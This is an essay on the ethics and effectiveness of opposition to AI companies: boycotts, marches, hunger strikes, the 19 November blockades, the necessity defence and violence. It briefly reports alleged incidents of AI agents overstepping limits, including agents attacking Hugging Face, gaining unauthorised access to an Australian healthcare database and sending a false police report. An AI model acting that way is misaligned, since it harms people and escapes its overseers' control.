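Fink and Schubert object that Hussain exempts people who buy purely on price and quality, so a boycotter who broke his rules could stop doing wrong by ceasing to care about anyone else. They also point out that one person's purchases rarely change anything. Even a fairly large boycott might not, which makes it hard to call lawmaking. If 100,000 people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, Anthropic would lose $24 million a year, or about 0.03 per cent of its annual sales at October's rate. Hussain's worry would be much more serious if a supplier of computing power threatened to cut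 Anthropic off unless it changed its policies. His conditions therefore make more sense for people with a lot of power over the company than for ordinary customers.

Other philosophers are more accepting of consumer pressure. Hassoun, in *Consumption and Social Change*, defends change that is actually positive, even if it isn't democratic, as long as it respects moral limits. MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defend what they call market vigilantism. Beck (2018) considers boycotts legitimate and suggests that campaigners be proportionate and transparent.

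Hussain's worry also applies to the companies. According to Fink and Schubert, he assumes that any practice that significantly changes society needs democratic controls. Automating AI research could change society far more than a boycott could. A developer planning this without a public mandate has little standing to object that its critics are unelected, though the rest of the public could still object to both.

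In *Boycotts and the Social Enforcement of Justice* (2017), Linda Radzik treats boycotts as a way for private people to enforce justice. She argues that whether a boycott is justified depends partly on what the boycotters are trying to do. Someone who cancels a subscription to avoid complicity is mainly deciding about her own conduct, and Hussain's rules aren't meant for her. Boycotters who want to punish the company need to be right that it did wrong, and should stop once it has made amends. It could be fair to pressure a company that is dangerous but blameless, though punishing it would be unjust.

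### Seven criteria

These writers disagree on many points, but their work supports the following criteria for opposition that breaks the law or puts heavy pressure on a company.

1. The harm at stake is grave. Opposition of this kind has costs for staff, customers and passers-by, and a minor fault can't justify them. Extinction is not the only harm that qualifies. A chatbot that repeatedly encouraged users to kill themselves would be grave enough.

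2. Other people can check the evidence. Sincerity isn't enough, since people can be sincere about almost anything. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence, so one that refuses to let outsiders test its safety claims can't fairly demand proof from its critics. Its refusal still doesn't prove that the claims are false.

3. The target is responsible for the risk and able to meet the demand. Anthropic can stop its own training runs, but it can't stop anyone else's. If a company can't do what protesters ask, their pressure can only punish it.

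4. The protesters have tried ordinary channels, or those channels are closed. Rawls didn't require people to exhaust every legal option, because they could go on repeating the same appeals for ever. In the United States the record is mixed. Several states have passed AI laws, but President Trump has rejected binding limits, and many people exposed to the risk live abroad and can't vote there. There may also be little time. If Daniel Kokotajlo is right that there are even odds of automated AI research by the end of 2028, people who spend five years lobbying may be too late.

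5. The means are proportionate. The harm an act does must not be excessive for the harm it aims to prevent. Protesters should count only the reduction in danger they can reasonably expect from their act, since one blockade will not remove the whole risk. Harm to bystanders counts for more than inconvenience to the managers who took the decision.

6. The act has a reasonable prospect of doing good. It does not need to be likely to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of people who hug trees to delay logging, which protects a forest for longer even if the loggers eventually return. A protest might similarly buy time or get an ignored problem onto the news. But people who block an ambulance for a protest that they know will achieve nothing are using the patient as a prop.

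7. The protesters' claims are true, as far as they can reasonably tell. Someone who joins a boycott because of a false claim has not really chosen to support it. Campaigners who fall into disclosure bias mislead people too. Companies should meet the same standard when they describe their safeguards.

### Why lawful protest needs less justification

Lawful protesters do not have to show that the danger is grave or that they have tried everything else. People inside an office can ignore a rally outside it, and if the speakers are wrong, other people can answer them and little harm has been done. A democracy that allowed only people with correct opinions to march would also need someone to decide whose opinions were correct. Protesters should still be honest and take care not to hurt anyone.

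Coercion needs more justification than persuasion because it takes away some of the target's choice. If the protesters are mistaken, the company can't just ignore them, and their mistake may harm its staff and customers.

Whether a protest is coercive is a separate question from whether it is legal. A lawful boycott can be coercive if it costs a business a large part of its income. The philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that a legal strike by ambulance workers may do more damage than minor vandalism. But five minutes of trespass may coerce hardly anyone. People planning a protest therefore have to justify how much pressure they apply and, if they break the law, justify that too.

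Martin Luther King thought appeals to conscience were not enough, and that non-violent protest sometimes had to force the other side to negotiate. His example shows that coercion can be part of a just campaign. But the people he marched with were suffering injustices that anyone could see, and many Southern states prevented them from voting. Most American opponents of AI companies can vote, and the harm they fear most has not happened yet.

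### Evidence when experts disagree

The usual argument for acting on a forecast is precautionary. Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. People who fear AI reason in a similar way. A company that delays a safe model can still release it later, though some people will have suffered from the delay, but nobody can correct the mistake of releasing a model that kills everyone. If critics have to wait for proof of the danger, they may not get it until the catastrophe happens.

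One objection is that this reasoning would justify opposing almost anything. Somebody can imagine a vaccine, a particle accelerator or a new religion leading to disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle also forbid precautions, because precautions carry risks too. An AI pause might delay treatments that would save many lives, or let an authoritarian government take the lead in AI, so opponents of a pause could also appeal to precaution.

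The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would guard against the worst outcome only where nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about gaining more than the cautious option offers. He also considers only realistic outcomes.

A fear is realistic when people can describe how the disaster would happen, researchers have observed some of the steps, and experts with nothing to gain take it seriously. This standard rules out many invented disasters, but the fear of losing control of AI meets it, given the attack on Hugging Face and the worries of researchers outside the companies. Yann LeCun and other sceptics also have serious arguments, so the danger is realistic but not established.

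AI fits Gardiner's condition about gains less well. A healthy 30-year-old may not mind waiting ten years for better medicine, but someone with a terminal illness will mind very much. The precautionary case is therefore stronger for a short pause, or for a limit on automated AI research, than for an indefinite ban on everything.

Even a realistic fear doesn't justify every act against it. Suppose that a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as the harm done by a blockade, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that one is coming. The expected harm is then equal to 50,000 blockades, and even a small chance of preventing it seems to justify the protest. But a blockade may also backfire, for example by turning voters against a law that would have helped. The expected benefit, measured in blockades, is:

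**50,000 × (chance it helps − chance it backfires) − 1**

If a blockade has a 3 in 10,000 chance of helping and a 1 in 10,000 chance of backfiring, its expected result is positive. If those chances are 1 and 2 in 10,000, its expected result is negative. Nobody can measure such small differences, so protesters can't justify a blockade just by pointing to the size of the catastrophe. They need some other reason to believe that it is more likely to help than to backfire.

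The more harm an act of opposition does, and the harder it is to undo, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A realistic possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a march, a boycott or a demand for outside inspections. People who want to stop a company's staff from working should also have good evidence that the company adds to the danger and that stopping work there will reduce it. No argument of this kind should persuade anyone to injure people. If a large enough fear could justify violence, people with opposite fears could both claim to be justified in attacking each other.

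### Is it fair to single out the best-rated company?

Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices even though it ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. A company can't defend itself just by pointing out that others are worse. Campaigners have limited time and money, so they have to choose which company to oppose first.

Protesters might choose Anthropic because it is helping to lead the AI race, because other companies copy it, or because its managers are likely to listen. They can put pressure on it for any of these reasons without thinking it is the worst company. A speaker at the protest might well be right that a change at Anthropic would matter most, but calling it the most careless developer would contradict the best available evidence.

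If campaigners always target the company most likely to listen, they keep putting the burden on the most responsive company and could discourage others from being careful and open. Suppose that better precautions and fuller disclosure raise a company's chance of becoming the main target from 20 to 60 per cent, and that a campaign would cost it $50 million. Being careful and open would then cost the company an extra $20 million on average (0.40 × $50 million), on top of the cost of the precautions. A rival that saw this might decide to publish less.

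Campaigners can reduce this problem by making the same demand of every frontier developer, saying honestly how the target compares with the others, and easing off when it does what they asked. Their reason for choosing a company also matters. Leading the race to automate AI research is a fair reason to choose Anthropic, but a frank warning in its prospectus is a poor one, because critics of the industry should want the other companies to be equally frank.

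### Testing the criteria on a conditional pause

One possible demand is that each frontier developer promise to pause if all the others credibly do. This meets several of the criteria unusually well. Each company can make the promise on its own, without waiting for Congress or a treaty. The demand also addresses the companies' best excuse for not pausing, because a company that made this promise would never have to stop while its rivals raced ahead.

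In principle, signing is easy for a company that would prefer everyone to pause. If even one rival refuses, the promise has no effect on the company's work. If every rival joins, the company gets the result it says it wants. The main difficulty is that a rival might pretend to pause and continue in secret. Let *J* be the value to the company of a joint pause, *R* the value of continuing to race, *L* the value of pausing while a rival secretly continues, and *p* the chance that this happens. Honouring the promise is worthwhile if:

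**(1 − p) × J + p × L > R**

With invented values of 100 for *J*, 60 for *R* and 20 for *L*, the company should pause as long as the chance of cheating is below 50 per cent. If it values a joint pause at only 70, the chance of cheating has to be below 20 per cent. So a company that sees only a small benefit in pausing will insist on much better checks. Large training runs need big data centres, which are hard to hide, but finding a data centre is much easier than telling from outside what it is computing. Embedded evaluators would help because they could look at the records.

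A refusal would be informative, but it could have several explanations. The company might prefer to race even if everyone else stopped. It might think that nobody could verify the pause, or that the proposed terms were too vague. Its lawyers might worry that agreeing with competitors to stop developing products would break competition law. Amodei, who opposes a halt but supports speed limits, might accept a pause in automated AI research but reject a full pause. Campaigners should ask for a company's reasons before treating its refusal as proof that it never minded the race.

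Requiring all the others to join also gives every company a veto. If nine developers each independently had an 80 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all nine would sign would be 13 per cent. With four developers, it would be 41 per cent. A promise that applied once every company close to the frontier had joined would be more likely to lead to a pause. Campaigners would also have to specify which work must stop, what counts as credible, and when the pause would end. Without those details, a company could sign for the publicity and later deny that the conditions had been met.

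Someone can reasonably support this demand without being sure that catastrophe is likely, because a pause that every developer joined could be short and wouldn't put any of them behind its rivals. That is enough to justify petitions, rallies, shareholder questions and perhaps a boycott. Blocking an entrance is harder to defend until companies have had a fair chance to reply to a precise version of the demand. Stronger pressure would be easier to justify if a company kept blaming its rivals for the race but refused for years to say on what terms it would stop.

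## Which forms of opposition are permissible

Opposition needs more justification as more of its burden falls on people who didn't choose to bear it. An employee who resigns in protest bears most of the burden herself, while people who chain a company's door shut put much of it on whoever is inside.

### Letters, resignations and boycotts

Employees can dissent or resign, which are the mildest forms of opposition because nobody owes a company their agreement or their labour. In July 2026 staff signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months later. Employees who sign letters risk their standing with their managers, and those who resign may also lose shares. They don't have to prove that disaster is likely, but they must be accurate, because the public gives extra weight to insiders' claims. They need a much better reason to publish confidential material.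 Publishing proof that a company hid a failed safety test could be justified, but publishing details of how it trains its models would mostly help its rivals.

On 17 September, marchers in San Francisco called on OpenAI's and Anthropic's employees to quit, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*. Quitting may ease an employee's conscience but still make the company worse. If 100 of a developer's 1,000 researchers would object to a reckless release and 60 of them leave, the company loses 6 per cent of its researchers, but the share who would object falls from 10 per cent to about 4. Employees who make models more capable therefore have a better reason to leave than those who test the models' safety, unless managers ignore the tests.

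Customers can also boycott a company. The QuitGPT campaign urges people to give up ChatGPT, and some of its members joined a march on Anthropic's offices in March, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. The boycott hurts OpenAI and users who liked the product, and it needs little justification beyond honest reasons.

A boycott should fit the complaint behind it. A person who switches from ChatGPT to Claude because of OpenAI's conduct rewards a company whose record she thinks is better. If she fears the race to build more powerful AI, switching achieves little, because her money still funds it. If 70% of the people who left OpenAI went to other frontier developers, the industry would lose only 30% of the customers OpenAI lost.

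### Marches and interruptions

The group Stop the AI Race organised marches in March, July and September 2026. In August, climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders founded the non-profit Irreplaceable, which organised a national walkout in October. This information comes from Futurism, Africanews, Hunter's *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (2026) and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

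| Date in 2026 | Where | Reported size | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic, then OpenAI and xAI | Nearly 200 | A public commitment from each company's chief executive to pause |
| 11 July | OpenAI, then Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Hundreds | An end to the race to build the most powerful AI |
| 17 September | OpenAI, then Anthropic and City Hall | Dozens | A pause until there are stronger safeguards and international rules; a local AI state of emergency |
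| 20 October | OpenAI, with rallies in 50 US cities and college campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI | A freeze while Congress and the public set rules |

Michaël Trazzi, an organiser for Stop the AI Race, called the March protest the biggest AI safety protest in American history. The July protest may have been bigger, although its turnout of "hundreds" could mean barely more than 200 people.

Marches like these only delay some traffic and take up police time, so anyone may organise one without first proving that AI is dangerous. Some of the demands were weak, since a mayor can do little about training runs in other states, but asking him to declare a state of emergency harms nobody.

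Interrupting other people's events needs a little more justification. In the autumn of 2026, activists from Pull The Plug, a British group with about 300 members, entered a London hotel where a senior Nvidia executive was due to speak at a dinner. They unfurled a banner and shouted slogans, and the protest ended in a scuffle at the door, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Hearing a serious objection was worth the few minutes the guests lost. A group that shouted down every industry speaker would be harder to defend, because it would deny others the hearing it wants for itself.

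### Hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist with the group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. He called on the company's managers and staff to stop their "reckless actions" immediately. Trazzi began a strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later, and The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) counted three strikers in all. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Reichstadter lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days and that neither company responded.

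Trazzi had asked for much less. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he explained that he wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to say publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. This is the conditional pause from the previous section. Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for something Hassabis might agree to within weeks.

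*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender, 22, began a third hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026 and was on his tenth day on 2 December. The daily updates he began posting on 23 November match that, though some reports put the count a day or two lower. A second protester joined him, and several others skipped Thanksgiving dinner in solidarity.

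Reports also differ on what would end the strike. Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026) lists several demands, including that Anthropic stop recursive self-improvement, stop training AI altogether, and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) says that Callender listed eight conditions and would stop if Anthropic or anyone else met just one of them.

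This greatly affects how reasonable the strike is. At October's rate of sales, 80 per cent of revenue would be about $65 billion a year, which no company with Anthropic's spending commitments could give up. But he also demands that Anthropic warn its users directly about its product. The company has already warned investors of existential risks, so telling users the same thing would cause it only some embarrassment and perhaps some lost sales. "Stop doing RSI" is a less useful demand, because Anthropic could truthfully answer that its AI does not yet build its own successors without people.

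Almost all the physical harm of a hunger strike falls on the striker, and an adult is entitled to risk his own health. The strike still puts pressure on the company by making its managers look responsible for his suffering. Callender told Tom's Hardware that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). He plans to move on to OpenAI afterwards.

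Forty days without food is extremely dangerous. The ten Irish republican prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 survived for 46 to 73 days, and Reichstadter said his body was beginning to shut down after 30 days. A hunger striker should therefore have medical supervision, a planned end date, and a demand that the company can meet before that date.

Some people who share the strikers' fears oppose hunger strikes. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a strike mostly wins attention from people who already agree and encourages others to harm themselves to get the same attention. Another replied that forum members were too quick to conclude that hunger strikes are useless. The worry about imitation is the stronger objection because it holds even if a strike does some good, and it gives campaign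 groups a reason not to celebrate long fasts.

### The blockades of 19 November

Protesters had already tried some of the methods they used on the day of Anthropic's listing. In early November, about a dozen people occupied the lobby of Anthropic's New York office, and another dozen or two protested outside (Pak, 2026, *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC*).

On 19 November, protesters held two separate blockades for different causes. In San Francisco, after the rally for a ban on recursive self-improvement, members of Stop AI blocked Anthropic's entrance, and KQED reported around four arrests. In New York, several dozen people rallied outside the Nasdaq building in Times Square, and police arrested four who sat down at the entrance (Pak, 2026, *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square*). Climate, housing and socialist groups were prominent at the New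 York rally and were more concerned with wealth, data centres, surveillance and war than with extinction.

Reports of the New York arrests vary slightly. In *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, Wilkins (2026) reports "at least four" arrests and describes protesters rushing to block the door. The organisers mentioned only "several" arrests. According to MetroToday's *Anthropic debutta in Borsa, fuori dal Nasdaq scatta la protesta* (2026), the protesters and security staff pushed each other before the sit-in, and police gave several warnings before removing anyone.

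The protest seems to have placed little burden on police, security guards and people trying to get in, and the protesters acted openly and stayed to face arrest. The shoving is harder to excuse, because a guard has no say over AI policy and could have been hurt.

The Nasdaq sit-in took place after the opening-bell ceremony, so it could hardly have stopped the listing. Nasdaq also doesn't train AI models, so it couldn't have met the demand to freeze their development. The sit-in is best defended as a brief appeal to the public. Stop AI's blockade had a more suitable target in Anthropic, which can stop its own work. But blocking one door for part of a day doesn't stop a model from being trained in a distant data centre, so the blockade was also mainly a way to get attention.

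### Checking the protesters' claims

People who ask others to join a protest or accept its consequences should get their facts right. The main claim at the New York protest was about pensions. Stop Funding Billionaires, which helped organise it, said Wall Street had rewritten its rules so that large AI companies could be "fast-tracked into workers' pensions", according to Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’*. The campaign warned that insiders would cash out and leave savers with the losses.

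An index fund copies a published list of shares, so when the compiler adds a company to the list, the fund has to buy its shares. Savers may then own shares they never chose. But Anthropic's listing did not trigger immediate purchases by every pension fund. FTSE Russell, which compiles several such lists, had published terms for accelerated entry, but it said on 13 November that Anthropic's admission would depend on meeting its criteria after the first day of trading. Pension funds can also choose other investments.

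The claim that pension funds would be forced to buy the shares is false in general, though roughly true of funds that track an index once it includes Anthropic. The likely loss to each saver is also smaller than the campaign's slogans suggest. If Anthropic made up 1 per cent of a $100,000 pension and lost half its value, the saver would lose $500. She would lose far more if AI shares fell together, as the campaign expects, but that is uncertain.

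New York state senator Aber Kawas made a graver accusation, telling the crowd that Anthropic's AI had been involved in the killing of schoolchildren in Iran. Wilkins reports that Claude was a key tool for the US military in that war, but Futurism notes that the Pentagon refuses to say whether it used AI to select the school as a target. Kawas had good reason to demand an answer, but not to present the link as established.

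### The necessity defence

The necessity defence excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater imminent harm. The usual example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. In California, defendants have to show that it is more likely than not that:

- they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm
- they had no adequate legal alternative
- they did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided
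- they believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have agreed
- they had not substantially contributed to the emergency themselves.

Protesters usually fail the second condition. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court heard the case of people who had disrupted an Arizona tax office to protest against American policy in El Salvador. It ruled that protesters who break an unrelated law to oppose a government policy can never claim necessity. The court reasoned that a legal alternative always existed, because Congress could change the policy, and that disrupting a tax office was unlikely to stop the harm. The ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, but a prosecutor could use the same reasoning against somebody who blocks an AI company's door.

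Courts don't always rule this way. In 2019 a Washington State appeals court held that a trial judge should have let the climate activist Ken Ward, who had closed a valve on an oil pipeline, argue necessity. His act was at least directly connected to the harm, because closing the valve stopped the oil.

Opponents of AI companies also have legal alternatives. Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, reports that four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November, a week before the blockades, to freeze frontier development. The plaintiffs include Irreplaceable's education fund and the consumer group Public Citizen. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies' AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's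 police, among other incidents. The companies have not yet answered these allegations in court, and the case may fail or take years. But while it continues, a blockader will struggle to persuade a judge that there was no legal alternative.

The requirement of an emergency is harder to apply to AI, because the last chance to prevent a permanent loss of control might come well before anyone is hurt. This is a good argument for judging imminence by the time left to act, but it doesn't show that blocking a particular door would avert the harm.

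### Stop AI in court

Stop AI has already tried this defence. On 22 February 2025 its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. Police told them they were on private property and could continue on a public pavement a few feet away, but the protesters refused to move, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026).

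Several members of the group had been arrested since 2024, but Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old former professor, was the first to stand trial in San Francisco. She planned to argue necessity, and her lawyer subpoenaed Sam Altman for evidence of the danger. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that the court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, whose standard for safe AI appears in the section on scorecards, testified for her.

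The jury convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026 on all four charges: trespassing, unlawful assembly, interfering with a business, and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer said the judge later dismissed the business interference charge because of "first amendment issues". She was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and to fines she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Gazetteer SF reported these details in *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

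The chain made this protest harder to justify than an ordinary sit-in, because a padlocked chain would still block the doorway in a fire, when people sitting there could move. The blockade also took place on a Saturday, when it probably interrupted little work. The police had offered the protesters another place to deliver the same message, which undermines a claim that the trespass was necessary.

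Kaufmyn did meet one of Rawls's conditions by acting openly and telling reporters before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. This is good evidence that she was sincere, but the jury had to decide whether she had broken the law. Its verdict doesn't bind other courts, so the people arrested in November can still try the same defence.

### Why violence fails even if the danger is extreme

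Philosophers who write about self-defence usually set three tests for harming someone to avert a threat. The harm must be necessary and proportionate, and the person harmed must be liable, meaning that they have lost their usual protection from harm because they are responsible for the threat. Violence against an AI company's staff or premises fails all three tests.

Violence isn't necessary, because it would not remove the danger and milder methods remain open. A frontier developer has many staff, copies of its models in more than one place, and rivals doing the same work. Even if lawsuits and elections would fail too, that is no reason to think violence would succeed, and it would probably make companies more secretive and governments more hostile to peaceful critics.

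A violent attack on an AI company isn't proportionate, because only the danger it can be expected to remove counts in its favour. If it removes none, the size of the feared catastrophe can't justify the injuries it causes, and those hurt may be neighbours, guards or firefighters.

Responsibility for the risk also doesn't justify violence against people connected to an AI company. A cleaner or an executive's child has done nothing to create the risk. A researcher makes a small contribution that someone else could make, and often sincerely believes she is reducing the risk. Executives bear more responsibility, which can justify criticism, lawsuits or dismissal, but injuring them would not stop the threat.

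At a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, David Krueger, who founded the AI safety non-profit Evitable, said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He was calling for non-violent action. The comparison would be a bad argument for violence, because hurting an employee wouldn't end the threat the way disarming a gunman does. Threats of violence are wrong for the same reasons, and they frighten people even if nobody carries them out.

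Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old member of Stop AI, disappeared after San Francisco police warned that he might be violent towards OpenAI. The story reached the national press in December 2025, according to Gazetteer SF. When Kaufmyn's trial began, nobody in the group had seen him since he disappeared, and she publicly pleaded with him to get in touch. The police warning does not establish that he attacked anyone, or that the rest of the group shared any plan for violence.

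### The movement's dispute over escalation

Campaigners who see the same danger disagree about whether to break the law. PauseAI, a confederation of groups in 17 countries, does not allow civil resistance. Morgan reports that Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI and bonded over their interest in civil resistance. Reichstadter later helped found Stop AI.

*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers and campaigners can warn of harm for years and be ignored because powerful interests profit from the technology. Activists then turn to direct action against the sources of the harm. The post's examples include "hacktivism", which is much harder to defend than a sit-in because people who fear AI agents breaking into computers should be reluctant to do the same.

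Pho describes a movement that is less open to drastic measures than its urgency would suggest. Campaigners can think extinction likely and still expect a blockade to do more harm than good, so their caution doesn't show that they disbelieve their own warnings, though critics sometimes treat it that way. But cautious campaigners should explain to the others what they would do if lawful methods kept failing.

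Activists don't always escalate. Trazzi went from a hunger strike to organising marches, and Kaufmyn said after her conviction that Stop AI was turning from company executives to the legislators in City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". Legislators are a better target for that demand than executives are.

### What companies may do in return

A company may ask trespassers to leave and call the police if they refuse. Its guards should warn people before using force, and use no more than they need. Offering Stop AI a nearby pavement in 2025 was a good approach, because it let people into the building without silencing the protest. But the court that sentenced Kaufmyn ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, which would seem to keep her off that pavement even for a lawful protest. Her lawyer said they would challenge the order.

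Companies may also ignore protesters, as Anthropic and DeepMind did in 2025. Giving in to one hunger striker could encourage others to starve themselves. But a company can avoid that risk by answering reasonable questions before anyone stops eating. DeepMind, for example, could state its position on a conditional pause at any time, as an answer to everyone who has asked.

Legal demands for documents can harm a company's critics more than a security guard can. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court, and said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics.

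Questions about Musk's money were relevant to that lawsuit, but messages about a state safety bill were much less so. A small group may also have to spend heavily on lawyers just to object to such a request. Companies should have to meet the same standard as protesters and seek only what they need, from people with a real connection to the dispute, at a cost proportionate to the stakes.

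## What public campaigns against companies achieve

Anthropic and Google DeepMind ignored the hunger strikers of 2025, and most campaigns against companies end without a concession. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that of 133 boycotts covered by large American newspapers between 1990 and 2005, about a quarter won a concession. The rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because boycotts without press coverage are less likely to succeed. But even a one in ten chance could be a reasonable prospect of doing good if the boycott places little burden on other people.

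### How campaigns put pressure on a company

Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* reports that the typical boycott has little effect on a company's sales. Many people keep buying out of habit, and many boycotters were never customers. Companies give in mainly to protect their reputations. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that boycotted companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of media attention. This effect was larger for companies whose reputations had already declined.

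Boycotts also attract more coverage when the company is admired. Boycotts of companies ranked high on *Fortune*'s "Most Admired" list got 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked companies, according to the Kellogg School. A campaign therefore probably has its best chance against a famous company whose reputation has just suffered, as OpenAI's did after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

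Protests can worry investors too. The New York Times reported 342 protests against listed American companies between 1962 and 1990. Over the 26 days around a protest, the target's shares did about 1 per cent worse on average than expected from the wider market's performance. Excluding companies with other big news at the time, the gap was 0.4 per cent. Protests about workers or consumers did more damage, as did those with longer news reports. The size of the crowd made no clear difference, which is encouraging for a movement whose largest marches have drawn a few hundred people. Companies that were already in the news a lot suffered less, perhaps because investors had already made up their minds about them.

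More recent figures are smaller. Share prices fell by an average of 0.1 per cent across 7,729 actions by campaign groups against American companies between 2010 and 2015. That is $2 billion for a company worth $2 trillion, but technology shares move by more than 0.1 per cent on most days. Anthropic's founders can also outvote its other shareholders, so a small fall in the share price puts little pressure on them.

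A company can respond to a boycott without giving in. McDonnell and King describe how companies publicise their good works, which dilutes the criticism without accepting any of it. An AI company could answer a campaign for a pause by announcing a grant for safety research. King has also suggested that companies may do better to wait for media attention to fade, now that there are so many boycotts.

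### What disruption does to public support

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on extreme protests, meaning protests that people see as harmful or highly disruptive. The participants, 3,399 in total according to Psyciencia, responded to stories about protests by movements from across the political spectrum, including animal rights and opposition to abortion. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less if its members used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five, they also supported its cause less, largely regardless of their own politics. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, people saw these protests as immoral and so felt less connection with the protesters.

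Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, found in two experiments with 2,772 participants that one group's radical tactics can increase support for a moderate group in the same movement. In the animal rights experiment, people read about a group that either held peaceful marches or used radical tactics, blocking offices and throwing blood and entrails over meat lorries. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group. Radical tactics cut average support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, but raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. In the climate experiment, radical tactics also increased support for the moderates, who seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims had little effect on support for the moderates.

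In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blockading the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after, and Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But a UN climate summit was taking place at the same time, and people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the summit and the protest.

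These three findings can all be true, because a blockade can make people dislike the blockaders but think better of their moderate allies. For example, Stop AI could lose supporters by blocking a door while the more cautious PauseAI gained some. In the animal rights experiment, though, the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained.

Other studies are less encouraging for moderate groups. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no gain for a moderate climate group when others used extreme tactics, and less support for policies such as a carbon tax. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on research with 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK. Extreme tactics turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that the tactics harmed the wider movement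 or its cause.

Most AI campaigners want policy change more than popularity, and there is little evidence that disruptive protest helps them achieve it. In most of Feinberg and colleagues' experiments, such protest reduced support for the cause. After the M25 blockade, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more supportive of climate policies.

Moderates can benefit from the contrast only if the public can tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth has been well known in Britain for decades. But few people could name a group that campaigns on AI, so a blockade may affect how they see everyone who worries about AI.

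### The comparison with genetically modified crops

The most hopeful precedent for AI campaigners is probably the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. In the mid-1980s most Europeans didn't know what the technology was. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Several countries banned crops that the EU had approved, and the large supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. In 1999 the EU stopped approving new GM crops for several years.

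Campaigners managed this with fairly small protests, some of them in costume, against companies that spent heavily on lobbying and advertising. They also had some luck, because mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep were in the news at the time. Neither had anything to do with GM food, but both probably made people more suspicious of it. The attack on Hugging Face is much more closely related to what AI campaigners fear, but it hurt nobody and most people never noticed its effects.

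In other ways, AI campaigners have a harder task than the GM protesters did. Several European governments included Green parties that shared the protesters' aims, whereas President Trump has rejected binding limits on AI. A European country could ban a GM crop from its own fields, but if California restricted the training of AI models, companies could train them in Texas. GM food also offered shoppers very little, while many people use chatbots every day. Campaigners could reassure those users that a ban on training stronger models wouldn't take away the ones they have.

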